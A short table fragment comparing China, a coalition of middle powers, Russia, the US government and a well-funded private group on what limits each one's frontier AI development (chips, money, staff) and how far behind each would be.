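| China | Advanced chips and their memory | Money to match American spending | 6–12 months behind |
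| Coalition of middle powers | Agreement to commit the money | American willingness to sell chips | 2–5 years from commitment to a first frontier system |
| Russia | Chips | Money | About 16 months behind with Chinese models to build on, 2.6–4.4 years without |
| US government without its companies | Experienced staff | Chips | 1–2 years to build a team and a first model, which would be 1.4–2.3 years behind on El Capitan alone |
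| Private group with $1 billion | Money | Chip deliveries | 1.3–2.6 years behind, for one model |
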